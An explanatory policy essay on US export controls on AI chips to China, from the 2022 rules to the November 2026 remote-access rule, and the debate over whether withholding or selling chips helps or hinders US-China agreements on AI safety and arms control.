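# AI chip export controls and international agreements on AI safety and arms control

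## The chips, the controls and the agreements

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of AI chips, the processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. The two governments have since begun to discuss the dangers of AI, and in September 2026 they agreed to set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Specialists disagree about how the export controls affect the chances of further agreement. Some think that a country that sells these chips to its rival gives up leverage that might have persuaded the rival to accept limits. Others think the refusal to sell is why the talks have produced so little. Understanding this disagreement requires some knowledge of what the chips do, how the American rules work and what kinds of agreement might be reached.

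### AI chips and the few companies that supply them

An AI chip performs a very large number of simple multiplications and additions at once, and training a model consists almost entirely of this arithmetic. The model predicts the next piece of a text, then software measures the error and adjusts billions of the model's internal numbers to reduce it slightly. This repeats over trillions of words. The computing power available for training is called compute.

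Training a large AI model takes far more than a hundred chips. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses special risks if its training took more than 10^25 operations (a one followed by 25 zeros). Nvidia's H100, on which developers trained many of the large models of 2023 and 2024, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second. At that speed, a single H100 would need roughly 300 years to reach the EU threshold, and 10,000 of them would need about twelve days. In practice, chips run well below peak speed during training, and the largest models now take far more than 10^25 operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the training compute of leading systems has doubled about every six months and has grown by a factor of 350 million in 13 years. Running a finished model also takes chips, since every answer needs fresh computation.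 Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant to the research institute RAND, said in early 2025 on the ChinaTalk podcast episode *EMERGENCY EDITION* that he expected a single data centre might one day hold millions of AI chips.

Very few companies can make AI chips. Nvidia and AMD, both American, design most of those sold outside China. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces nearly all of their advanced designs, and for the finest patterns it needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. A government that can give orders to two or three of these firms and persuade the governments of the others can therefore keep chips from a buyer. Ansari lists three properties that distinguish compute from the other ingredients of AI: outsiders can detect it, because large data centres use a lot of power; suppliers can withhold it; and regulators can count it. Algorithms have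 none of these properties, and anyone can publish one online.

China is becoming less dependent on foreign AI chips. The market researcher TrendForce expects Chinese suppliers, led by Huawei and Cambricon, to take nearly 80 percent of the country's AI server market in 2026, and foreign suppliers' share to fall from 34 to 21 percent, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). Market share is a poor guide to the quality of Chinese chips, because Washington forbids the sale of the best American chips and Beijing has discouraged companies from buying the permitted ones. But it does show that Chinese buyers have domestic alternatives.

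### How an export control works

In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, decides which AI chips need an export licence. BIS defines controlled chips by performance rather than by name. Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 has a TPP of about 16,000. Because numerical thresholds are clear, engineers can design chips around them. Nvidia did so with the H20, a weaker chip it developed for China to comply with the American rules.

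Whether an exporter needs a licence then depends on where the chip is going, who will receive it and what the recipient will do with it. China belongs to Country Group D:5, the countries under an American arms embargo, and BIS treats Macau the same way. The agency also looks at the headquarters of a company's ultimate parent, so a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Europe counts as Chinese. Under its foreign direct product rules, BIS claims authority over chips that foreign factories, such as those in Taiwan, make with American technology. A controlled chip stays under control even after someone builds it into a foreign-made server, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

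How much a licence requirement restricts exports depends largely on how officials review applications. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse a licence unless the applicant gives them a reason to grant it. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each sale on its facts, with no default answer. For some destinations, they presume approval. The review policy also affects how many licences companies apply for. When BIS moved one class of chips from presumed denial to case-by-case review in January 2026, it expected about 100 more applications a year from that change alone (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). A government can also open or close the trade quickly by changing its review policy, without touching the list of controlled chips, which makes licences easier to bargain with than a statute.

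### The American rules from 2022 to 2026

The first broad controls came on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced chips and the equipment for making them, but left older generations of chips largely alone. BIS said it wanted to restrict China's ability to build advanced weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses, according to Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* (2022). BIS later described the targeted chips as "critical for military advantage".

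A year later, on 17 October 2023, BIS tightened the rules. The 2022 version had restricted chips partly based on how fast they could exchange data with other chips, and Nvidia had responded by selling versions with slower connections in China. BIS replaced that test with one for performance density, a chip's processing power relative to its size. It also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to stop buyers from routing chips to China through third parties, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. By then the stated purpose had widened well beyond weapons. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security BIS Issues Concurrent Rules*, the December rules aimed to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair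 its chip industry. Beijing had from the start called the controls an attack on its economic rise.

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip exports worldwide. Close allies would have had nearly free access to chips, and arms-embargoed countries would have had none. Dozens of countries in between, including India, Israel and Poland, would each have had a national cap on computing power. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) describes the scheme. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

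The new administration both tightened and loosened controls on chip sales to China. In April 2025 it stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 there, but in July it told the company that it would grant licences. In December President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a considerably stronger chip. BIS put this into effect in January 2026 by moving the H200 and similar chips to case-by-case review, with conditions on volume, testing and customer screening. In a statement in BIS's *News and Updates* (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge, argued that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stayed under a presumption of denial.

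### The rule of 16 November 2026

A company in Beijing can train a model on chips it hasn't imported by renting time on them in a Malaysian data centre over the internet. For years the American rules hardly restricted this. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that the rules didn't cover providers of computing capacity, because they ship nothing to the user. Chinese companies rented computing capacity this way on a large scale. In early 2025, Dylan Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis told ChinaTalk that ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, was a top customer of Oracle's and Google's cloud services. He also said that Malaysia was adding about three gigawatts of data centre capacity within a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and that Chinese companies accounted for much of the new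 capacity.

BIS released a rule on 16 November 2026, effective three days later, that closes part of this gap. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre gives, or will give, companies from China or another D:5 country access to more than 12 million TPP in total. That is the peak computing power of about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At full speed, 750 such chips would take about five months to perform the 10^25 operations of the European threshold, so the limit still allows modest work but not training a leading model in a reasonable time. WilmerHale calls the limit notably low, because the Diffusion Rule let companies export more than twice as much without a licence.

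Several provisions make the limit harder to evade:

- Data centres that pool their resources count as one, so an operator cannot split a large cluster into small ones on paper.
- The rule also reaches a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a Chinese company. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this as looking through the direct customer.
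- If a data centre will not or cannot give enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of the forbidden use.
- The duty continues after delivery. An operator that already serves restricted companies above the threshold has 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

Separately, exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the use, because BIS sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" in these countries. Exporters already needed one for about 40 other countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Most shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence, with a presumption of approval, but shipments to certain approved buyers there do not.

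BIS made two notable exemptions. Recipients in the five countries need no licence if their headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States and the supplier files monthly reports. The data centre rule also exempts computing power that serves only "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social networks use to rank products and posts, if the exporter reports the arrangement. The Commerce Department considers these systems less of a security threat, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips*. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that the same rule formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

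It is unclear how much the rule will restrict in practice, because BIS will judge data centre licences case by case and has not explained its criteria. WilmerHale also questions whether the existing statute supports every part of the rule, because BIS had supported a bill to give it power over rented computing. Congress has not passed that bill, the Remote Access Security Act.

### Five kinds of agreement

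Safety agreements between states range from a promise to meet again to a treaty that stops a project, and chip sales probably don't affect them all in the same way.

The least demanding kind of agreement is an exchange of information, in which officials tell each other what risks they see and what they do about them. American and Chinese officials met for this purpose in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to make the exchange more formal. The White House calls the result the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term for AI, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), uses "artificial intelligence" but otherwise matches, describing an exchange of views on risks and benefits, with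 another round in November. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent lead the dialogue and had already held a first session, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. They also lead the trade talks, and the dialogue is part of the trade consultations.

The September agreement also provides for an incident hotline, which goes a step further because each side undertakes to warn the other when something goes wrong. So far it is more an intention than a working channel. Berkowitz notes that nobody has made clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to disclose. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, said both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling the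 other country, and probably assign technical staff to the job.

In a shared declaration, governments publicly state a principle without any means of enforcing it. The only one so far dates from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden affirmed that human beings, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. At the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, Xi said that the two countries should "ensure that AI is always under human control", while Trump told Fox News that both leaders wanted moderate safety rules, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. These were separate accounts of a conversation, not a common text.

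Limits on military use would bar the United States and China from using AI in certain ways, such as selecting human targets without a person's approval. The two countries have no binding agreement of this kind. The 2024 nuclear statement is the closest in subject, but it is a statement of principle and has no provision for verifying compliance.

They also have no agreement on limits to development, which would restrict how powerful a model a company or state may train. There are only proposals. Ansari reviews several, including a chip agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, an agency like the one that inspects nuclear plants, and a "pause button" that would cap the operations chips can perform. Nearly all depend on devices that nobody has yet built to the necessary standard, such as tamper-proof meters on the chips. Chip sales could affect this kind of agreement most directly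 because, unlike a hotline, it would require inspectors to count a country's chips, and the number of chips also determines what the country would give up.

Trump and Xi did not sign an AI safety pact in Beijing in May 2026, though some websites report that they did. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the official American list of results, covers items from Boeing aircraft to beef and poultry but nothing on AI. Stan (2026) reports in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the two sides discussed shared safety standards but signed nothing, and that the American trade representative said chip controls had not come up.

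### The question and five answers to it

People disagree about whether selling AI chips to a rival or refusing to sell them makes agreements on AI safety and arms control harder to reach or keep. One camp sees a sale as giving something up for nothing, because the chips improve the buyer's prospects if talks fail and the seller can no longer use them to bargain. Critics of the controls see the refusal to sell as the real obstacle, because Beijing views it as an attempt to hold China back and has little reason to accept limits from a government trying to do that. A third policy, close to what Washington has tried with the H200, is to sell older chips and withhold the best, in the hope of keeping Chinese companies dependent on American technology without giving up the lead. Others would keep chip policy out of safety talks so that a trade dispute cannot end discussions about accidents. Some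 would negotiate an agreement about the chips themselves, with access to them as the reward for limits that both sides can verify.

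## The case that selling chips gives away bargaining power

Supporters of the export controls argue that China will accept limits on its AI only if it expects to do badly without an agreement, and that selling it AI chips improves its prospects without one. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put this view briefly during the Beijing summit of May 2026, when he told CNBC (2026) that the two governments could hold full discussions about AI "because we are in the lead". He said he doubted the same talks would happen if China were that far ahead.

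Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published the same day, is a longer version of the argument by an AI company. It describes two possible futures. In one, the United States closes the gaps in its chip controls and stops Chinese companies from distilling American models (training their own models on the American models' answers). American models are then 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028, and Washington has "significant leverage" to win Beijing's cooperation on AI governance and other matters. In the other, Washington leaves the gaps open or relaxes the rules, and Chinese models trail by only a few months. Anthropic says it supports safety talks with China and thinks they are most likely to succeed when the American advantage is large.

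*How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, which Chris McGuire published just before the summit, proposes narrow talks about safety that exclude export controls. Meanwhile, the US would tighten the controls until its lead grew from about eight months to 18 or 24, a policy McGuire calls "maximum pressure". McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, led US-China AI policy in Biden's National Security Council and had earlier worked on arms control with Russia. Other supporters of the controls compare them to weapons in a disarmament negotiation, which a country gives up only as part of a treaty.

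These arguments combine three independent claims. The first is that withholding chips leaves China worse off if there is no agreement. The second is that a lead gives American developers time to work on safety, even if China signs nothing. The third is that the United States has already suffered the diplomatic harm from the controls, so easing them would gain it little.

### A worse alternative for China

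A government deciding whether to sign an agreement compares it with what it expects to happen otherwise. If Chinese companies can't get enough chips, Beijing should expect to fall further behind in an unrestricted race, and a limit on both countries should look more attractive. McGuire thinks the present gap is too small for this to work, because Beijing believes it can catch up and won't accept limits that would stop it. A Commerce Department analysis put a leading Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind the best American ones, according to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* (2026). McGuire expects that if the gap were wide and growing, Beijing would fear American AI enough to value even modest constraints on it. He also thinks China would be more likely to comply, because better American models would help Washington detect cheating and respond to it.

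This argument matters most for agreements that China would otherwise refuse. China may need little pressure to cooperate on keeping terrorist groups from designing biological weapons with AI models, since neither it nor the United States wants that to happen. In a July 2026 statement published by Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that limited cooperation against such weapons might be possible because it is in China's interest too. By contrast, Beijing might refuse to cap how powerful a model Chinese companies may train unless its alternative to an agreement were poor.

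Such a cap would also have to bind the United States, or China would get nothing from it. Washington has shown little sign of wanting this. Kumari reports in *AI slow down* (2026) that President Trump has opposed calls to slow AI development because he fears losing the lead. A longer US lead could make China more interested in mutual limits but the United States less willing to accept them.

The evidence for the claim is weak. Bessent was describing his own negotiations, and he couldn't know how talks would have gone if China had been ahead. The United States was also ahead in May 2024, when the two governments met in Geneva. By McGuire's own account, the American side sent technical experts to discuss shared risks, and the Chinese side sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. McGuire could answer that the lead was never wide enough to end Beijing's hopes of catching up. That may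 be right, but it means past talks can't confirm his prediction.

Some of his evidence supports the opposite conclusion. He reports that Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and that they blame concessions to Washington for weakening the Soviet Union. People who believe this might be especially suspicious of an agreement that the United States offered while it was two years ahead.

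### Time to work on safety

A lead could reduce the dangers of AI even if the talks fail. Anthropic argues that in a close race, companies feel pressure to release models sooner and test them less, while governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. With a lead of a year or more, American developers could slow down without China overtaking them.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) says he would use the time for alignment work (getting models to do what people intend). He believes another year or two of it could greatly reduce the risk of a serious accident. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because models were then too weak to show the failures that worry him, but current models do show them. He proposes that outside evaluators work inside each leading company, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the rate of unchecked progress,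 and that their governments then seek to coordinate with authoritarian states. As Kumari notes, he accepts that the size of the American lead restricts how far the democracies can slow down by themselves.

Chip controls can make room for a slowdown by maintaining a lead over China, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would still have reasons to release models before each other. Someone would have to arrange the slowdown, and Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination between the companies are legally difficult and would need government support.

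Using a lead for safety also conflicts with using it for bargaining. If American companies slow down for six months and Chinese companies don't, the gap shrinks by about six months and China's prospects without a deal improve. Anthropic and McGuire avoid much of this problem by assuming that tighter controls will make the lead grow. If the lead only stays the same, Washington has to choose how much of it to use for safety and how much to keep for bargaining.

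Anthropic has a commercial interest in chip controls. They hold back Chinese developers, whose cheap models compete with its own, and perhaps leave more chips for American buyers. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) accuses Amodei of acting on that interest. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports a similar accusation in the United States in July 2026, when critics said Anthropic wanted to protect its business from open-weight models, which anyone can download. Amodei replied in Anthropic's statement that he had never sought a ban on open-weight models, and that protecting American companies from competition "has never been my goal".

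Anthropic has also turned away some business by refusing to serve companies anywhere in the world whose majority owners are based in China, according to its Senate testimony (Chhabra, 2025). Nvidia, on the other side of the dispute, would profit from sales to China. Mint's *Anthropic versus Nvidia differ on how to contain Chinese AI* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, valued that market at up to $50 billion. McGuire, who writes for a think tank, reaches much the same conclusions as Anthropic. Anthropic's interest is still a good reason to look for other evidence before accepting its estimate of how large a lead the controls could produce.

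### Whether the United States has already paid the price

The broad controls are now four years old, and some supporters conclude that they have already damaged relations beyond what easing them could repair. In their view, Beijing made up its mind about American intentions long ago and would not change it because Nvidia could sell more chips, so easing the controls would give up the advantage without recovering trust. Critics answer that trust can partly recover. A government that withdraws a hostile measure may still look less trustworthy than one that never adopted it, but it should look more trustworthy than one that keeps it.

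Trump's decision to allow sales of the H200 offers a partial test. In September 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it an "olive branch" that China had not really taken up, and concluded that there was no need to relax the controls further, according to IANS's *China ignored US chip offer, says Lutnick*. Beijing let only a small number of companies buy the H200 and capped the quantities because it wanted them to use Chinese chips, The Korea Times reports. By May the administration had approved the sale of nearly 900,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies, as Myre reports in *Business opportunity or security threat?* (2026) from a list that a House committee released, but approvals don't show how many chips were delivered. The approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, both of which the Pentagon has linked to China's military.

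So the offer seems to have earned little goodwill, as the "already paid" argument predicts. But this is weak evidence for the argument, because none of the published conditions required China to do anything on AI safety. Beijing's response therefore reveals little about what it would give for chips in an actual trade.

The argument also covers only existing controls, but Anthropic and McGuire want stricter ones. The consultant Paul Triolo told The Korea Times that Chinese officials regard any new control as a breach of the October 2025 trade truce and would retaliate by restricting rare earths. These metals go into magnets, motors and many weapons. Anyone who wants to tighten the rules has to show that the extra lead is worth the extra retaliation, and the harm done in 2022 doesn't help show that.

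### Pressure and concession

Export controls can help Washington negotiate with Beijing in two ways. They put pressure on China by leaving it worse off for as long as Chinese companies can't get equivalent chips elsewhere. Washington can also offer to lift the controls in exchange for a promise, but this concession has value only if Beijing believes that Washington might lift them.

American officials have mostly said that they won't bargain over chip export controls. In September 2026, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer called the best chips "the crown jewels of American technology" and said the trade negotiations didn't cover them, according to Reuters' *Details on our trade talks with China to come Monday* (2026). Before the Shenzhen summit in November, officials again said that the controls were not up for negotiation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes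 ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026).

This position keeps the controls as pressure on China but gives up the option of easing them in exchange for an agreement. If the controls will stay whatever Beijing does, signing brings no relief from them. They can still make an agreement more attractive, but only if it offers something China would value more if it were weaker. For McGuire, that is a limit on American AI. His plan is consistent, but it depends on a concession that the Trump administration has shown even less willingness to make than selling chips.

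Countries that disarm as part of a treaty do eventually disarm, so if the comparison with disarmament holds, Washington should hold the chips back now and be ready to sell them for a good enough offer. McGuire also opposes selling chips without concessions in return, but would keep the controls out of the talks and offer Beijing no relief from them at any stage.

Washington keeps some of this bargaining power even if it sells early. It can't take back a chip after delivery, but it can refuse the next shipment or withhold the next generation. It does lose the chance to ask for something in return for the chips already sold, and it loses some of its pressure on the buyer, who can train models on those chips for years.

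Critics also object that the Biden administration adopted the controls to hold back China's military and its AI, not to win a safety agreement. Supporters can reply that the controls can still provide leverage, which might help a future government that does want limits on AI. But if Washington wants to hold back Chinese AI in general, a safety agreement wouldn't remove its motive for the controls, so China has little reason to expect that signing one would end them.

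Amodei's September essay said that his proposed measures could "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years" and that a global slowdown would need China's cooperation. The Chinese technology commentator Xiang Ligang called this contradictory, according to Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026). The two positions are logically compatible, because a state can seek a lead in order to negotiate from it. But Chinese officials would have to believe that the United States would stop pressing its advantage once they agreed to terms, and the controls themselves don't give them that assurance.

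### How long the controls bite, and how long they last

*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the British institute Chatham House, questions whether chips will remain a bottleneck. Smugglers get around the rules, developers learn to do more with less computing power, and smaller models become useful for more tasks. The paper cites DeepSeek, which produced a competitive model far more cheaply than its American rivals. If controls lose their effect in this way, they become less useful both as pressure on China and as something to concede, because China won't give up anything for access to chips it no longer needs.

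Anthropic replies that more efficient methods multiply the value of computing power rather than replace it. Finding those methods takes many experiments, which also need chips. It adds that executives at leading Chinese AI companies call the shortage of computing power a main constraint. McGuire regards the loopholes as a policy choice that Washington could reverse. Chatham House accepts that the controls limit the computing resources of Chinese companies, so the disagreement is mostly about how long the effect will last. If China's own chips improve quickly, a government that means to trade the controls for an agreement should do so soon, before they lose their bargaining value.

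Chatham House also calls recent American policy "inconsistent and mercurial". Its main concern is allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies have to plan around Washington's decisions, but the criticism also applies to bargaining with China. In little more than a year and a half, Trump reversed himself on the H20, opened the way for H200 sales and then restricted remote access to chips abroad. According to Myre, Huang had personally persuaded him to allow many of the sales. If Beijing expects American companies to win another exemption, it can wait for the chips without conceding anything. A promise to lift the controls is also worth little to Beijing if it expects Congress or the next president to restore them.

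Supporters of the controls see this as a reason to hold the policy steady. Jenkins (2026), in *Selling Our Way to National Insecurity*, argues that a government which relaxes its controls to suit business interests contradicts its own account of what national security requires. Congress could steady the policy by writing the controls into law, and GZERO Media expects it to add some to the annual defence bill (*The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*). A statute would make the pressure more credible, because a president couldn't drop the controls after a good meeting with Xi or a chip company's chief executive. It would also make the controls harder to trade, because American negotiators would need to win a vote in Congress before they could promise to lift them.

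## The case that the controls themselves block agreement

Critics of the export controls doubt that pressure will get Beijing to agree to limits on AI, because Chinese leaders who feel held down will distrust any limit that Washington proposes. Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, defended the controls in the Washington Post in January 2023. But in 2026, after a book tour in China, he told The Wire China that they were "an act of aggression". He said that loosening them to secure a safety pact would be "a trade worth considering".

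Mallaby wouldn't lift the controls unilaterally, and he thinks talks could begin while they remain. But he believes Washington has gained little from them, because he estimates that Chinese models are only about six months behind. In a debate with McGuire on the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, he argued that the Biden administration was wrong to treat China, rather than terrorists and rogue states, as the main danger from AI, because it gave up the chance of Chinese help in keeping the technology from the other two.

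McGuire replied that the administration had considered managing AI jointly with China but decided that a large American lead was safer and that Beijing wouldn't cooperate in good faith. Nobody can now test which of them is right about 2022. Mallaby's evidence about Chinese attitudes comes from about 30 conversations in eight days, mostly with academics and technology companies. He was struck that people raised AI safety before he did, but his translator warned him that the Communist Party wanted to do little except accelerate.

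### How the controls could make agreement harder

The controls affect what Chinese officials believe about American aims. Because AI chips have so many civilian uses, they can easily see a ban on the chips as an attempt to hold back China's whole economy, and some American supporters of the controls have encouraged that view. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo's mid-2025 essay in the Cairo Review, quotes a plan Dario Amodei published in late 2024. Under the plan, democracies would withhold chips from their adversaries until the adversaries preferred to "give up competing with democracies" and share in the benefits of AI. Amodei doesn't speak for the American government, but a Chinese official who took the plan as American strategy would expect any agreement to lock in China's defeat.

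That belief could also make China less careful when no agreement is on offer. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) warn that if Chinese leaders come to see American AI as a threat to their rule, they may cut corners on safety or even start a war. Brundage and Werner advise Washington to reassure Beijing that it doesn't mean to destabilize the Chinese government. In April 2025, they thought Chinese leaders didn't yet see AI this way. They didn't ask for an end to the controls, which they credited with slowing China's progress somewhat.

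The controls also make American offers of cooperation harder to believe. If the United States proposes a cap on computing power for both countries, Chinese officials will remember that the US already tries to impose one on China alone. Anthropic expects a larger American lead to help safety talks. According to the news site Domino Theory, Triolo objected that the company hadn't explained how the talks would survive the diplomatic effects of stricter controls. He added that describing Chinese progress as the product of loopholes and theft would make technical dialogue "harder, not easier".

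McGuire's counterexample comes from the Cold War, when the United States quietly cooperated with Moscow on locks that prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without a code. Both governments wanted to keep their weapons from thieves and rogue officers, and they cooperated despite their hostility. The example is good evidence that rivals can share safety measures that don't reduce either side's strength, but it is weaker evidence about limits on AI development, which would reduce the strength of both.

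Limits of that kind would also expose China to enforcement of the controls. Inspectors would need to count its AI chips, some of which are smuggled. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that smuggling would supply 7 percent of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). An honest declaration of China's chips would help American investigators trace the smugglers' suppliers. Unless the agreement included an amnesty, Beijing might therefore refuse inspections that it could accept if all its chips were legal.

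The controls also give Beijing a complaint to raise in any negotiation. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a former Biden administration official recalls that China was at first unreceptive to the idea of AI talks, partly because it was unhappy with the controls. Singer, like McGuire, writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) that the Chinese delegation came to Geneva in 2024 with the controls in mind. Beijing could easily raise the same complaint in the newer dialogue, which is part of the trade consultations. China's commerce ministry announced the dialogue's first session in a briefing about tariff cuts and a new trade council, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

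China's foreign ministry said that the United States had abused export controls and that the rule of 16 November "runs counter to the consensus" between the two countries. The ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the measures "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures but also asked for consultations, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*.

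Yet none of these statements made ending the controls a condition for discussing AI safety. In late September, Guo had said that China was willing to continue the AI dialogue on the basis of "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Three days after BIS released the November rule, Xi met Trump in Shenzhen as planned, and the Chinese account of the meeting did not mention chips, CNA reports. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that the chance of AI safety talks had probably narrowed, but she said the change began with the scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. She said Beijing saw infighting in Washington and didn't know whom to talk to. So although the grievance is real, Beijing can choose when to press it. That makes talks less dependable but not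 impossible, and Triolo overstated the case when he wrote in 2025 that American policy "has blocked" progress on an international safety regime and would continue to do so.

Finally, the controls reduce what China stands to lose if relations break down. A country whose companies depend on American chips has a reason to avoid a quarrel that would interrupt the supply. The trade truce of October 2025 rests on a similar interest. In September 2025 Washington extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and in October Beijing answered with sweeping controls on rare earths. Both then shelved their measures. The Business Times describes a tacit bargain since then, in which the United States holds back on new technology controls in return for Chinese minerals. The November rule strained that bargain, which American officials said China was already failing to honour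 in full. The truce supports the critics' point that trade can reward restraint, but it also supports those who want to use controls as leverage, because each side shelved a restriction to be free of the other's.

### The claim to peaceful technology

China also makes the complaint in legal terms, arguing that states that accept limits on weapons are owed access to technology for peaceful use. Treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons contain versions of this idea. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for instance, gives its members a right to take part in "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and information for peaceful nuclear energy.

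In 2021 China proposed a UN resolution that extended this language to technology in general. It had 27 sponsors, including Russia and Pakistan, and its full text appears in the Chinese foreign ministry's *The 76th UNGA First Committee Adopted Resolution Promoting International Cooperation* (2021). The preamble recognizes an "inalienable right of all States" to exchange equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes, in line with their international obligations. The requests that follow are more modest. The resolution urges states not to keep restrictions that conflict with those obligations, and asks the secretary-general to collect governments' views, including on "undue restrictions on exports to developing countries", and report back the following year.

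The General Assembly's disarmament committee approved the draft by 75 votes to 55, with 43 abstentions. Britain, speaking also for France and the United States, said that none of the three weapons treaties recognizes a right to technologies or sensitive materials, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves 60 Texts, Rejects 1*. Switzerland objected that the request for a report challenged the legitimacy of export control regimes. Brazil supported the right but abstained because the sponsors had not accepted amendments to balance the text. India, Mexico, Chile and Argentina also abstained. Viet Nam, Singapore and Indonesia voted in favour. BIS tightened chip licensing for Singapore and Indonesia, among other countries, in November 2026.

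The full UN General Assembly adopted *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2021) as resolution 76/234 on 24 December 2021, by 78 votes to 53 with 32 abstentions. Most states that voted for or against it sided with China, but more states opposed the resolution or abstained than supported it.

The resolution is a weak legal basis for claiming AI chips. General Assembly resolutions of this kind don't bind states, and this one builds on treaties about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. China has accepted no comparable treaty limits on AI that could entitle it to chips in return. Beijing objects to restrictions it considers undue, and to Washington deciding alone which ones are justified, rather than to export controls as such. Guo warned against a "technological iron curtain" on 4 December 2026, but Beijing has itself proposed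 controls on Chinese AI tools that can hack and were trained on sensitive data, according to News' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026).

The Assembly adopted the resolution almost ten months before the first broad chip controls. In December 2022 it adopted a second resolution with the same title (2022). China's objection to Western export controls is older than the dispute over AI and covers much more than chips, so it would probably outlast a relaxation of the chip rules. If the United States and China ever negotiate a treaty on AI, China would probably ask for a clause that guarantees members access to technology, much as the weapons treaties do.

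### Trust as the scarcer ingredient

An agreement needs some pressure and some trust, and critics of the controls think Washington has enough pressure but too little Chinese trust in its intentions. They argue that the United States would have great economic and military power over China even if it sold chips freely. On this view, a policy that adds to American bargaining power while reducing Chinese trust makes an agreement less likely.

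Critics of the controls argue that ending a hostile act restores some of the lost trust, and they give two examples. Asset prices fell sharply after Trump announced tariffs in April 2025, then partly recovered when he reversed some of them, even though he could have changed his mind again. Chinese and American soldiers fought each other in Korea in the early 1950s, yet the United States granted China permanent normal trade relations in 2000. Neither case closely resembles the present one. Investors gained from lower tariffs whether or not they trusted Trump, and the recovery after Korea took half a century. The examples make it plausible that lifting the controls would help relations, but they don't show that it would help soon enough to matter for AI.

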